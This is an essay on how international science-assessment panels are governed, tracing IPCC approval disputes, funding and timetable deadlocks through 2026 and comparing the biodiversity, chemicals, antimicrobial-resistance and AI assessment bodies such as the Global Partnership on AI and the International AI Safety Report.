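The start of the talks also showed that governments' trust was limited. In 1989 the heads of the WMO and UNEP had set up a small task force on a convention, with three members from the panel. Tolba hoped to keep the discussion technical and out of the General Assembly, as he had with ozone. Brazil and Mexico objected. Developing countries had played little part in the panel's first assessment, and both governments thought climate policy was inseparable from economic development. They pressed the Assembly to take charge, and the United States eventually backed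 them. Many other developing countries, particularly in Africa, supported the panel.

This setback probably helped the IPCC. Once governments had somewhere else to bargain over commitments, the panel no longer had to propose treaty terms and could keep to assessment.

After Rio, the negotiators began to ask the panel for specific work. The convention obliged countries to report their emissions by comparable methods, which the panel supplied with the OECD. In 1994 the panel also produced a special report on three subjects the negotiators had asked about, in time for the first conference of the convention's parties in March 1995. But Ripert's successor, Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, complained in public that the panel suffered from a "Dr. Frankenstein Syndrome". He said it had nourished the idea of a convention and now would not feed it. He cited a workshop that the panel had postponed from April to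 October 1994, although negotiators needed the results in August.

Officials of the two bodies had started to meet regularly in 1993, and the panel later introduced short technical papers, which took about six months to produce. The authors drew only on reports that governments had already approved, so the papers did not need another line-by-line session. Estrada-Oyuela's complaint about the delay is a good sign that the panel had won recognition, since negotiators would hardly have minded waiting if they had not needed the findings.

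### The price of a life, 1995

The panel's worst failure to win approval was over economics. In 1992 it reorganised Working Group III to assess the costs of climate change and of policies to limit it. One chapter of the group's 1995 report reviewed estimates of the damage warming would do. David Pearce, an economist at University College London, and Rajendra Pachauri of the Tata Energy Research Institute in India helped write it. The damage included deaths, and to add these to losses such as damaged crops, the economists needed a monetary value for each death.

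They used the "value of a statistical life". The IPCC's *Working Group III* report of 2001 explains that this method converts what people would pay to reduce a risk of death into the value of saving one unidentified life. Suppose that 100,000 people would each pay $10 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. People with low incomes cannot pay as much, so the method gives lower values in poor countries. Agrawala cites figures of $1.5 million for OECD countries and $150,000 for developing ones. The journalist Fred Pearce (1995), in *Global row over value of human life*, puts the lower figure at $100,000, a ratio of fifteen to one.

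The chapter passed both expert and government review, according to Times Higher Education. Objections began when its contents became widely known. Before the parties to the convention met in Berlin in spring 1995, India's environment minister, Kamal Nath, wrote to ministers around the world to denounce the calculations as "absurd and discriminatory". The Global Commons Institute, a London pressure group that led the campaign against the chapter, published text from the letter, in which Nath also objected that the economists had not adjusted for differences in purchasing power. In Britain, Sir Crispin Tickell, whom The Independent describes as the prime minister's chief adviser on the environment, called the figures "ludicrous".

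The critics also worried that governments could conclude from the work that it was cheaper to let the warming happen. Aubrey Meyer of the Global Commons Institute said the work put the damage from a doubling of carbon dioxide at 1.5 to 2 per cent of gross world product, and the cost of preventing it at more than 2 per cent. David Pearce replied that the chapter contained plenty to justify action.

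Working Group III met in Geneva from 24 to 28 July to approve its summary. Down To Earth's *Choppy weather at climate meet* reports that India, China, Cuba, Brazil and Peru said the work contained errors, that Cuba rejected the text outright and that Brazil lodged a formal protest. The objecting delegations wanted every life given the same value, preferably the higher one. The panel's rules required the summary to reflect the chapter, and David Pearce would not change the chapter. He told Fred Pearce that it was "a matter of scientific correctness versus political correctness". The session ended without an approved summary, which had never happened before.

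David Pearce also argued that averaging the values would hardly alter the conclusions, and that science gave no reason to apply the higher value to everyone. Suppose that warming kills one person in a rich country and ten in a poor one. Agrawala's figures put each death at $1.5 million in the rich country and $150,000 in the poor one, so the total damage is $3 million, half of it in each country. If every death is valued at the average of about $273,000, the total is unchanged but the poor country's share rises to 91 per cent. If every death is valued at $1.5 million, the total rises to $16.5 million. The economists were right about averaging, but the choice of value could still greatly change the result, as their critics said, and data on what people pay to avoid risk cannot show which choice is fair.

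Governments approved a new version in Montreal in October. A British minister confirmed to parliament that it reflected the reservations about valuing lives differently (Hansard, 1995). The approved *Summary for Policymakers* states that there is no consensus on how to value statistical lives or add them up across countries. It explains how the damage estimates change if all lives are valued equally, at either the average or the rich-country value. It also gives published estimates of $5 to $125 of damage per tonne of carbon, without endorsing any of them. Governments had added warnings to the economists' numbers but had not removed them. The panel later moved towards the critics. According to the IPCC (2007), its 2001 assessment recommended uniform weights, based on average world income, "in order to treat all human beings as equal".

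Agrawala blames the failure on the authors' freedom to disregard reviewers and thinks closer supervision would have prevented it, but this may be too simple. According to the approved summary, virtually all the literature put a lower value on lives in poor countries, so a reviewer checking the chapter against that literature would have had to call it accurate. Expert review was poorly suited to finding India's objection, because economists could find the chapter credible while the Indian government found it illegitimate. The approval session exposed the objection three months before governments signed off on a text they could all accept. Without that session, the chapter would have gone out under the panel's name, and India might well have denounced the panel along with the chapter.

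### The attack on the 1995 attribution finding

Working Group I had a different problem that year. Critics had long mocked climate models for implying about twice as much past warming as thermometers had recorded. New model runs took better account of smoke and dust, which cool the climate, and came close to the real trend. The group judged that people were probably responsible for part of the warming.

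At the approval session in Madrid, delegates argued over the last few sentences for a day and a half. After midnight, Bolin suggested calling the human influence "discernible" instead of "appreciable". In the American Institute of Physics' account, tired delegates applauded and the chair brought down the gavel before the Saudi representative could object. Until then, business and environmental groups could also speak during line-by-line approval. Participants in Madrid saw the Global Climate Coalition working with the Saudi and Kuwaiti delegations, apparently to delay the session, and the panel limited how much such groups could speak.

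Opponents then attacked Benjamin Santer, a main author of the report, for editorial changes he had made to it. The American Institute of Physics says he had followed the panel's procedures and describes the attack as vicious and personal. The panel responded by adding review editors to its process. Under the 2013 rules, each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who may not oversee material they wrote or reviewed. The change also partly corrected a fault Agrawala had found, that authors were accountable to nobody for how they treated comments.

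Governments used the finding despite the attack. Timothy Wirth, the chief American negotiator, took it as a reason to commit to a binding treaty, and in 1997 governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol, which set emission limits for rich countries.

The United States changed course in 2001, when President George W. Bush renounced the protocol. His administration suspected that the panel's second chair, Robert Watson, had biased its reports, and insisted that he should not have another term. A majority of governments, with strong support from developing countries, elected Pachauri, one of the economists from the 1995 dispute. Because governments were members of the panel, the United States could act on its dislike of the panel's conclusions through the panel's own election. But many scientists could see that Watson had lost his post for political reasons.

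### The errors of 2007 and the InterAcademy review

Pachauri was still chair when critics found mistakes in the 2007 assessment. The best known was a statement by Working Group II that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, far sooner than the evidence supported. The panel admitted in January 2010 that the claim was poorly founded. It had passed both stages of review. It appeared in one of the long chapters, which governments accept as a whole, not in the summary they approve line by line.

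In March 2010 Pachauri and the UN Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, asked the InterAcademy Council to examine the panel's procedures. The world's science academies had created the council to advise international bodies, so the reviewers did not answer to the panel or its member governments. The council made its recommendations that August. The governments took until June 2012 to finish acting on them, with decisions on management, conflicts of interest and communications (IPCC, 2012).

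The changes dealt mainly with accountability. Governments created an executive committee in 2011 so that the panel could respond to problems between plenaries. They also adopted a conflict-of-interest policy for authors and bureau members, and a protocol for handling possible errors in published reports. At Kampala the IPCC (2011) addressed the transparency of review, anonymous reviewing and the conduct of approval sessions. Under the amended procedures, the panel publishes the drafts, the reviewers' comments and the authors' responses once a report is final, so anyone can see why an objection was rejected.

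Governments neither loosened nor abolished line-by-line approval after the crisis. The glacier error gave them no reason to, because it was in the text they had examined least closely.

### Does approval dilute the science?

John Houghton, who had chaired Working Group I, wrote in 2007 that governments had never changed a summary for policymakers for political or ideological reasons. Few people who have studied the sessions would now agree. De Pryck describes fights in 2014 over a graph that grouped emissions by countries' income and a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked. Several governments wanted both left out while they were negotiating the Paris Agreement, and frustrated authors said the document had become a summary *by* policymakers. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* reports that in 2023 Finland tried to have fossil fuels named as the root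 cause of climate change, Saudi Arabia resisted, and the line did not appear. Authors may also leave out a point because they expect a government to block it.

Defenders of the approval process can cite a study by four researchers at the Carnegie Institution for Science. Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* reports their finding that the process often makes summaries slightly longer but clearer. One of the four, Chris Field, called approval "a little jewel", but he had co-chaired Working Group II and so had a stake in the answer. Clarity is also not the main issue, because a clear summary can still omit what a powerful government did not want to read. A better defence is that governments edit only the summary line by line, so a passage they strike out can survive in the chapters, though far fewer people read them.

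In return, governments are supposed to be bound by the result. Pachauri told a UN summit in 2009 that they had "full ownership" of the panel's latest report because they had approved it. The 2018 report on warming of 1.5°C tested this commitment. The United States joined in approving the summary, then asked for a statement in the minutes that approval did not mean endorsing all the findings. At the next climate conference it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report.

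Approval clearly did not commit the United States to any policy, but the American delegates evidently thought that others would treat it as endorsement without the disclaimer. The quarrel at the conference was more about a verb than about the science. Approval makes a finding awkward to deny, which is useful in a negotiation, but Pachauri implied that it did much more.

Agrawala suggested in 1997 that a large majority should be enough to approve a summary, so that one or two governments could not hold up the rest. Hughes and colleagues report that De Pryck has proposed a bigger change, in which governments would approve the outline and comment on drafts, but the authors would decide the final text. Either reform would produce blunter summaries that governments could disown more easily, and the governments most likely to do so are those whose emissions or oil exports matter most. Agrawala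 doubted that governments would give up a power they were used to. He also thought that poorer countries had a particular reason to keep the plenary sessions, which were often their only chance to ask the authors in public what had happened to their experts' comments.

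## Later panels and the shrinking appetite for new ones, 2005 to 2026

The WMO asked for an intergovernmental mechanism on climate in mid-1987 and founded the IPCC a year later. The planners of all three panels in this section looked to the IPCC as a model, but their panels took four to seven years from first proposal to founding. Governments were still creating panels in 2025, when they founded one on chemicals and the UN AI Panel within about two months of each other. But they had grown warier of paying for panels and of what the findings might commit them to. By late 2026 the IPCC was weeks away from losing permission to spend its own money.

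### The biodiversity platform

In January 2005, President Jacques Chirac of France told a conference in Paris that biodiversity needed a counterpart to the IPCC. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a large one-off review with UN backing, came out the same year, and many of the scientists involved wanted a permanent body to continue its work. After a consultation that lasted until late 2007, UNEP took over and held meetings of governments in Malaysia in 2008, Kenya in 2009 and South Korea in 2010.

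At the first of these, many governments were not convinced that they needed a new body. Biodiversity already had several treaties, and the Convention on Biological Diversity had its own scientific advisory body, which a new panel might duplicate. Developing countries also worried that a panel dominated by scientists from rich countries could weaken their position in the ongoing negotiations over who should profit from genetic resources. They held much of the world's biodiversity, but most of the experts worked in rich countries.

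UNEP answered the first doubt with a study of the gaps in existing arrangements, which governments had requested before they would go further. It found plenty of assessments but no regular process that served all the treaties, and little capacity in poorer countries to produce or use the results. To address the second doubt, governments meeting in South Korea agreed that the new panel should help countries build their own expertise as well as write assessments. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) also draws on Indigenous and local knowledge, so more people count as experts. Velasco and colleagues point out that this makes assessments harder to write, because authors have to reconcile different kinds of knowledge, and that subjects such as land rights make consensus harder to reach.

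The platform's standing in the UN took longer to settle. In December 2010 the General Assembly, in resolution 65/162, asked UNEP to convene a plenary to get the platform working, but left the platform's institutional form open. Delegates meeting in Nairobi in October 2011 disagreed over whether the Assembly had already created the platform or had only asked UNEP to call a meeting. The argument ended in Panama City in April 2012, when 94 governments established IPBES themselves as an independent intergovernmental body. It is not part of the UN, although UNEP provides its secretariat.

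IPBES had some recognition from the UN General Assembly before it was founded, as the Assembly backed the idea more than a year before the platform existed. Velasco and colleagues put recognition after the founding, writing that IPBES began with an agreement among governments and "later received General Assembly recognition". The early backing did not bring money from the UN's regular budget, and IPBES depends on a trust fund. Velasco and colleagues warn that the constant need to raise money may influence its priorities.

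### The panel on chemicals, waste and pollution

The chemicals panel started with an advantage because governments did not spend years debating whether it was needed, as they had with the biodiversity panel. In March 2022, only a year after a group of researchers called for a chemicals panel in the journal *Science*, the UN Environment Assembly, UNEP's governing body, decided that one should exist. Governments set up a working group to negotiate the details and hoped to finish by the end of 2024.

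The working group was meant to finish the founding documents in Geneva in June 2024, but it ran out of time with much of the text still in square brackets, which mark wording that negotiators have not agreed on.

Developing countries wanted the panel's formal functions to include capacity building, meaning help with training, data and laboratories. Other governments feared that this would turn an assessment body into a channel for aid. Governments also disagreed about how far to involve the chemical industry. Companies hold much of the data on their own products and employ many of the toxicologists, so the panel would lose expertise if it excluded them, but admitting them freely would damage its credibility. A third dispute was over whether to allow majority votes when consensus failed. Voting would stop one state from blocking the rest, so a state that expected to be outvoted would oppose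 it.

The talks resumed in Punta del Este, Uruguay, in June 2025. Governments included capacity building in the panel's functions and, on 20 June, established the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Panel on Chemicals, Waste and Pollution. They reached agreement partly by leaving the rules of procedure for the panel's plenary to settle. The IPCC's founders had also put off procedural questions, but the IPCC started work before it had organised opponents. Governments and companies now know from the IPCC's history how much a rule on voting or authorship can matter.

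### The antimicrobial resistance panel

Antimicrobial resistance develops when bacteria and other microorganisms stop responding to the medicines that used to kill them. The European Commission associates it with more than 4.7 million deaths worldwide. Setting up a panel on it took seven years, even though no government disputes that it is a problem.

In 2019 a UN coordination group recommended creating the panel, a group of political leaders and a partnership platform for other organisations. The panel was not the first of these to be set up; the other two came earlier, according to the Quadripartite Joint Secretariat on AMR, which serves the four international organisations responsible for the subject: the World Health Organization (WHO), the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the World Organisation for Animal Health and UNEP. In September 2024 governments adopted a political declaration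 at the UN that asked the four organisations to establish the panel in 2025.

The main design question was how much say governments should have. An early draft gave them a larger role than the next one, published in November 2025, which made a committee of 30 experts the panel's decision-making body. Global Strategy Lab (2025) judged this structure simpler but noted that it engaged governments less directly. A group of outside organisations and individuals, writing in the Center for Global Development's *Proposals for improving the Draft 1 of the Founding document*, welcomed the change as a step towards an independent panel led by experts but thought the structure still fell short of what the panel would need.

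This went against advice that planners had received a month earlier. Hughes and colleagues had concluded from the IPCC's experience that the people who must act on an assessment should help make it, though they also warned that participation brings politics into the work. A committee of 30 avoids most of those politics and should cost less than a plenary of nearly 200 governments, but health and farm ministries will be able to treat the panel's conclusions as someone else's opinion.

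South Centre's *Independent Panel on Evidence for Action against Antimicrobial Resistance (IPEA)* (2025) gives 10 December 2025 as the planned launch date and recommends that the panel start small. allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that the four organisations launched the panel at a ministerial conference in Abuja on 7 December 2026, almost a year later than planned. The European Commission promised the still untested panel €2.5 million over three years, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pledges €2.5m to global fight against deadly drug-resistant infections* (2026).

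| Panel | First proposal to founding | Main points in dispute | Legal form | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity (IPBES) | 2005 to 2012: seven years | Overlap with treaty bodies; influence of rich countries' scientists; status in the UN | Intergovernmental panel outside the UN; UNEP provides the secretariat | Trust fund, voluntary contributions |
| Chemicals, waste and pollution | 2021 to 2025: four years | Capacity building; role of industry; voting | Intergovernmental panel, founded at a meeting that UNEP convened | Voluntary contributions |
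| Antimicrobial resistance | 2019 to 2026: seven years | How much say governments should have | Independent expert panel, launched by four international organisations at governments' request | EU pledge of €2.5 million over three years |

Three cases are too few to show a trend in speed, and the chemicals panel was set up faster than the biodiversity platform. Governments took five years to formally request the antimicrobial panel, and launching it took a little over two more.

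### Why governments hesitate

The easiest objection to state is cost, although these panels are cheap by the standards of governments. The IPCC's budget for 2027 is $11.7 million, according to La Nación's *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*, which would come to $60,000 each if its 195 members shared it equally. But contributions are voluntary, so a government can attend without paying, and every additional panel asks much the same donors for more money.

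Staff time may be a heavier burden. Each intergovernmental panel needs officials who can read long drafts, collect comments from several ministries and sit through week-long sessions. A large foreign ministry has enough staff for this, but in a small country the same few people may cover climate, biodiversity and chemicals. Hughes and colleagues add that a panel's parent organisation tends to determine which ministry handles it. The antimicrobial panel has four parent organisations, so up to four ministries in each country could expect to be consulted, or expect another ministry to deal with it.

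The main objection to IPBES was that it would overlap with existing bodies, and this objection to a new panel becomes more plausible as panels multiply. Existing agencies also have scientific committees, budgets and staff to protect. A government that wants to stop a new panel can object on grounds of efficiency, whatever its real reason.

Some governments fear that findings will turn into obligations. The IPCC's first report led to treaty negotiations within months. Keating (2026), in *Q&A*, notes that its fifth assessment, published in 2013 and 2014, has received credit for informing the Paris Agreement's temperature goals. A state that expects to lose from regulation therefore has reason to resist at the assessment stage, before anyone proposes a treaty. The calls for capacity building are related, because developing countries wanted some assurance that a panel would bring help as well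 as demands.

The UN's shortage of money makes all this worse, as the radiation committee's empty posts show. A panel that relies on donors can also run short. In March 2026 the IPCC's secretariat told governments that spending from its trust fund had exceeded contributions in both 2024 and 2025. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026) reports the secretariat's forecast that the cash would run out by the end of 2028 if nothing changed.

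### The timetable of the seventh assessment

The IPCC was due to be at its busiest in those years. Its seventh assessment began in July 2023, and in January 2024 governments agreed to publish the final synthesis report in 2029. But they could not agree when to publish the three working group reports on which the synthesis depends, and they failed again at each of the next five sessions, the last in Addis Ababa in October 2026. Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is ‘unprecedented’ in IPCC history* (2025) appeared after the fourth failure.

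The argument is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The next stocktake ends at the UN climate conference in late 2028 and is supposed to guide the following round of national targets. If the working group reports appear in time, governments will have to discuss their targets with a new assessment available.

Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that many developed countries, the small island states and the group of least developed countries want all three reports in 2028. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted, saying a longer schedule would allow sounder science and wider participation. Poor countries are therefore on both sides, and some delegations within the least developed group, such as Tanzania's, have stressed that they need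 more time.

The case for delay has some merit. The panel chose its authors only in August 2025, and the stocktake's technical phase, in which experts and officials go through the evidence, ends in June 2028. Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, calls this schedule of under three years unprecedented. Bomzan writes for Third World Network, a group of NGOs that follows the talks, and reports the slower camp's arguments more fully than most coverage. India argues that the IPCC's work is broader than monitoring one agreement, and that a five-year stocktake and a longer assessment cycle cannot stay aligned. It told the March session that even if the present reports were ready in 2027, the next set would miss the 2033 stocktake. The panel discussed this mismatch as early as 2017 and considered shortening its cycle to five years, lengthening it to ten with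 interim updates, or keeping it at seven and writing special reports for each stocktake. The group that studied these options could not agree on any of them.

Supporters of the 2028 deadline reply that an assessment loses much of its relevance if it arrives after the decision it is meant to inform. The Netherlands made this point in March, and Hungary denied that later deadlines would allow more people to take part. An expert quoted by Keating thought that if the assessment were no longer timed to the stocktake, opponents of the Paris Agreement would use that to weaken the agreement.

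By October delegates had reduced the choice to four schedules. Two would finish all three reports by September or October 2028. A third would move the report on cutting emissions to February 2029. The slowest would keep the science report in May 2028 but publish the report on impacts in April 2029 and the one on emissions in July. Under all four, only the science report would appear before the technical phase ends. The other two could still reach ministers before the conference, so the timing matters, but the fast schedules offer less than their supporters sometimes suggest. They would publish the emissions report at most ten months earlier than the slowest schedule, a difference governments have now argued about for almost three years.

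Such a small gap suggests that some of them are arguing about something else. At the March session in Bangkok, Saudi Arabia, with India's support, demanded the removal of an annex on a scientific workshop about tipping points, the thresholds beyond which parts of the climate system may change abruptly. Saudi Arabia also asked that every decision, even on procedure, require consensus, which would give each member more chances to block decisions. Those demands have little to do with how long a small delegation needs to review a draft. Kenya's concern about back-to-back reviews, which several other African delegations shared, is easier to take at face value.

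Both camps in Bangkok appealed to inclusion. The provisional agenda omitted the timetable, and the countries that wanted slower reports insisted on adding it. Others objected that many small island states had stayed away because they did not expect the subject to come up. The panel even failed to approve the minutes of its three previous sessions. Germany and France wanted the minutes to show which country had said what, while Saudi Arabia and India were content to leave speakers unnamed.

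### A budget with three weeks to spare

Saudi Arabia had warned in March that the panel might not be able to agree a budget without a timetable. At the October meeting in Addis Ababa, the panel agreed neither, and the chair, Jim Skea, suspended the session and called it a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026). Governments at the annual UN climate conference in Turkey in November also failed to agree on a text that covered the timetable among other matters, according to New Vision's *Scientists urge end to impasse over UN climate reports* (2026).

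The panel still had some cash, but its rules bar the secretariat from spending it without an approved budget. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate quoted in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the December talks, explained that without one the secretariat could not pay for authors' meetings, plenaries or its own daily work. The consensus rule that had once made the IPCC's findings hard to disown also let any government shut the panel down by blocking its budget.

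Delegates met again online from 1 to 3 December 2026 and agreed on a partial budget for 2027 early on 4 December. Skea called it a "severe compromise". The panel said in a press release that the agreement would let it continue work on all its planned reports. In Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026), Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, called that account "optimistic", even "misleading", because the work would go on under very difficult conditions.

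Meeting online saved money but kept some members out. More than 30 African countries had written beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad told Carbon Brief that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. If the panel cuts costs by holding more sessions online, it will lose some of the participation that the trust fund was set up to pay for.

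Governments again postponed a decision on the timetable, this time to a meeting in Singapore in March 2027. Skea had said that all the reports could be published by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, the countries that wanted a later schedule have largely got one, even though the panel has not agreed to it.

### The American withdrawal

The United States did not take a leading part on either side of the timetable dispute, and had meanwhile decided to leave the IPCC. On 7 January 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum directing the government to withdraw from 66 international bodies, 31 of them within the UN. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists two science panels, the IPCC and IPBES, and the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, but not the radiation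 committee or the chemicals panel.

The memorandum lists both panels under "Non-United Nations Organizations". That is correct for IPBES but odd for the IPCC, which two UN agencies, the WMO and UNEP, founded and still sponsor. Neither agency is on the list. Any member of the WMO or the UN can join the IPCC, so a later administration could rejoin by sending a delegation, without ratifying a treaty.

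The effects so far are hard to separate from problems the panel already had. Governments first failed to agree the timetable two years before the memorandum, and the trust fund was already in deficit in 2024. The loss of American money can only deepen that deficit, though South Korea said in March that it would double its contribution for the year, and Sweden promised an increase of 150 per cent. The European Union, one of the three largest contributors, warned the panel not to assume that past donors would keep giving the same amounts, and Britain said it was reviewing its contribution.

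American scientists have continued to hold posts in the panel as individuals. Kate Calvin was still co-chairing the working group on cutting emissions at the March session, and Ko Barrett was interim secretary before the October one. The government's absence will matter more when summaries come up for line-by-line approval, starting with a special report on cities in Singapore in March 2027. American delegates requested a disclaimer in 2018, but they may not attend the Singapore session.

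JURIST's *Trump orders US withdrawal from 66 international organizations, including UN climate bodies* (2026) quotes the White House's complaint that many of the bodies promote "radical climate policies, global governance, and ideological programs". Opposition to climate policy alone would not explain leaving the International Cotton Advisory Committee or the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, both on the list. General hostility to international institutions would explain those withdrawals, but not why the radiation committee was spared. That omission may mean little, since the memorandum says that the review of other organisations is continuing. Judging by the list, the IPCC was exposed to both objections, as an international body that deals with climate change.

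Other governments' objections are easier to sort into general ones and ones tied to a panel's subject. Objections over voting rules, capacity building and the burden of reviews have come up on both climate and chemicals, and would arise for a panel on almost any subject. Saudi Arabia's resistance to a workshop on tipping points was specific to climate change, and the dispute over industry experts was sharpest where companies held the data. The antimicrobial panel had the least contentious subject of the three and still took seven years, which suggests that general reluctance or slowness can delay a panel even when few object to its subject.

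## AI assessments by smaller groups of countries, 2018 to 2026

The biodiversity platform and the antimicrobial panel each took seven years to set up. For AI, some governments tried a quicker route, in which a few willing countries start work and hope others will join or at least use the results. Canada and France tried it in 2018 with a panel modelled on the IPCC, but by the time it opened in 2020 it had become a body for practical projects. Britain tried it in 2023 by commissioning a report from independent scientists. The report continues, although the United States government stopped backing it before the February 2026 edition.

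### The panel that Canada and France proposed

President Emmanuel Macron suggested an international panel on AI in March 2018, when he released France's AI strategy, according to the United Nations University's *Why We Need an Intergovernmental Panel for Artificial Intelligence*. On 7 June, just before that year's G7 summit, he and Justin Trudeau, Canada's prime minister, called for an "international study group" that could become a global point of reference for research results and best practices (Government of Canada, *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, 2018). In December they named it the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence and proposed a mandate.

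The case for copying the IPCC was that AI's effects were as complex and uncertain as those of climate change. The United Nations University article argued that a panel could supply a base of facts and benchmarks for measuring progress. Canada and France wanted the panel to do more than assess research. Under the mandate published by Canada's Prime Minister, it would also convene international AI initiatives, and industry and civil society would take part alongside scientists and governments. Engadget's *Canada and France will explore AI ethics with an international panel* (2018) quoted the panel's purpose as supporting AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth".

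Governments that joined this panel had to accept a view of what AI should be for, whereas a government can accept the IPCC's findings on warming without agreeing to any climate policy. Outsiders were also unsure whether the new body was a science panel. *International AI ethics panel must be independent* (2019), published in *Nature*, described a committee that would advise on ethics and urged its founders to shield it from undue influence.

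Canada and France first looked to their allies to join their planned global panel on ethical AI. Mounir Mahjoubi, the French minister for digital affairs, expected the other G7 countries and EU members to take part. Global Government Forum's *French and Canadians to launch global panel on ethical AI* describes plans for a steering committee, a secretariat, working groups and an annual conference of experts, with a formal launch at the G7 summit in Biarritz in August 2019. In May 2019, Mahjoubi's successor, Cédric O, said in the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019) that France was working hard to bring in other countries, "especially within the G7".

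The United States was the only G7 member to hold out. American officials argued that the panel would duplicate work at the OECD and might lead to restrictions that slowed innovation. The complaint about duplication had some basis, because OECD governments, including the American one, had agreed on AI principles in May 2019. The fear of restrictions is harder to justify, because the panel could only study and recommend, though its mandate's emphasis on values may have looked like a first step towards rules.

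Canada and France renamed the project the Global Partnership on AI, and the OECD agreed to host its secretariat, which dealt with the first objection. The United States joined in May 2020. Its chief technology officer, Michael Kratsios, presented membership as a way for democracies to counter China's use of AI. American reluctance, which in 1986 had led to a panel that governments controlled, this time led to a body that did less assessment than its founders had planned.

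Canada and France announced their plans for the Global Partnership on AI in 2018, and it opened in June 2020. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) correctly dates the launch to 2020, while *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives 2018. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* lists the founding members as the EU and 14 countries: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, Britain and the United States. Neither China nor any African country was a founding member.

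### What the Global Partnership on AI achieved

The partnership's stated aim was to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy". Its experts worked in groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, co-chaired the group on responsible AI, and Science|Business reported hopes that his presence would give the body immediate credibility. The groups published reports on separate projects but did not regularly assess the whole field, as the IPCC does, although that feature of the IPCC had inspired the proposal.

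By August 2024 the partnership had 28 countries and the EU as members, about twice as many as at the start, and Canada and France paid for centres in Montreal and Paris that supported the experts. It is less clear whether governments used the findings. Pouget and colleagues write that the partnership researched a range of AI issues, but that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 created momentum for a separate effort on advanced systems. When Britain, a founding member, wanted an assessment of those systems in 2023, it commissioned a new one with the support of many of the other members, which suggests that they did not consider the partnership the right body to produce it.

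In 2024 the partnership became part of the OECD. Pouget and colleagues say the OECD absorbed it, while *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes it as joining the OECD's networks of AI experts. The merger broadened participation in the OECD's work somewhat, since India, which is not an OECD member, was chairing the partnership at the time. It also put what remained of the Canadian and French plan for a global point of reference inside an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries.

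### How scientists produce the International AI Safety Report

At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government commissioned a narrower report, a review of the science on risks from advanced AI, with support from 28 countries and the EU. The government asked Bengio to chair the review. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) describes him as a winner of the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and a member of the UN's Scientific Advisory Board.

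The review covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. It leaves out narrower tools such as facial recognition and recommendation algorithms, even though these already affect many people. It assesses risks and ways of managing them, but not benefits.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out the rules, which give the chair the final decision on scope, writers and wording. An Expert Advisory Panel advises the chair and must meet at least twice during each report. Each participating government nominates one member. The EU and the UN also nominated members from the start, and the OECD did so from the first full edition.

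Work on an edition begins when the chair settles the scope and appoints the writers and a group of senior advisers. The writers review existing research and do no experiments of their own. Because AI researchers often publish important results without waiting for peer review, the rules allow high-quality sources that have not been peer reviewed. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), outside specialists read early drafts first. The writers then send a combined draft to the advisory panel, the senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society before making the changes they consider appropriate.

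If members of the advisory panel disagree about the substance, the chair and the secretariat look for consensus, and if they cannot find it, the chair decides. Panel members then see a nearly final version and can have their disagreement recorded in a footnote or an appendix. Unlike delegates at an IPCC approval session, they cannot hold up a sentence until the wording changes. Nominating a member does not commit a government to the text, and each full edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it.

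Of the two designs, this is an independent expert panel that consults governments. Bengio wrote that Britain's agreement to give the scientists complete independence mattered to him. Pouget and colleagues object that Britain set the rules unilaterally, so the other governments had no part in deciding how much influence they would have.

### From the interim version to the 2026 edition

The interim version came out in May 2024, six months after the commission and in time for the next summit, in Seoul. Its 75 experts included advisers nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The American member was Saif Khan of the Department of Commerce, and the Chinese member was Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In a closing note to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, Bengio (2024) acknowledged that the short schedule had left many important issues unaddressed or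 only briefly covered. He had excluded companies from the drafting to avoid conflicts of interest, which protected the report's credibility but kept out many of the people who knew most about the newest systems. He invited companies to submit evidence for the next version.

Only one member of the advisory panel, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, recorded a dissent. He thought the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers would take less notice of a report that made the outlook seem bleak whatever anyone did. He also asked for more on democratic processes, education and human rights. The other 31 members may have been content with the text, or some may have seen little reason to object to a document that did not bind their governments.

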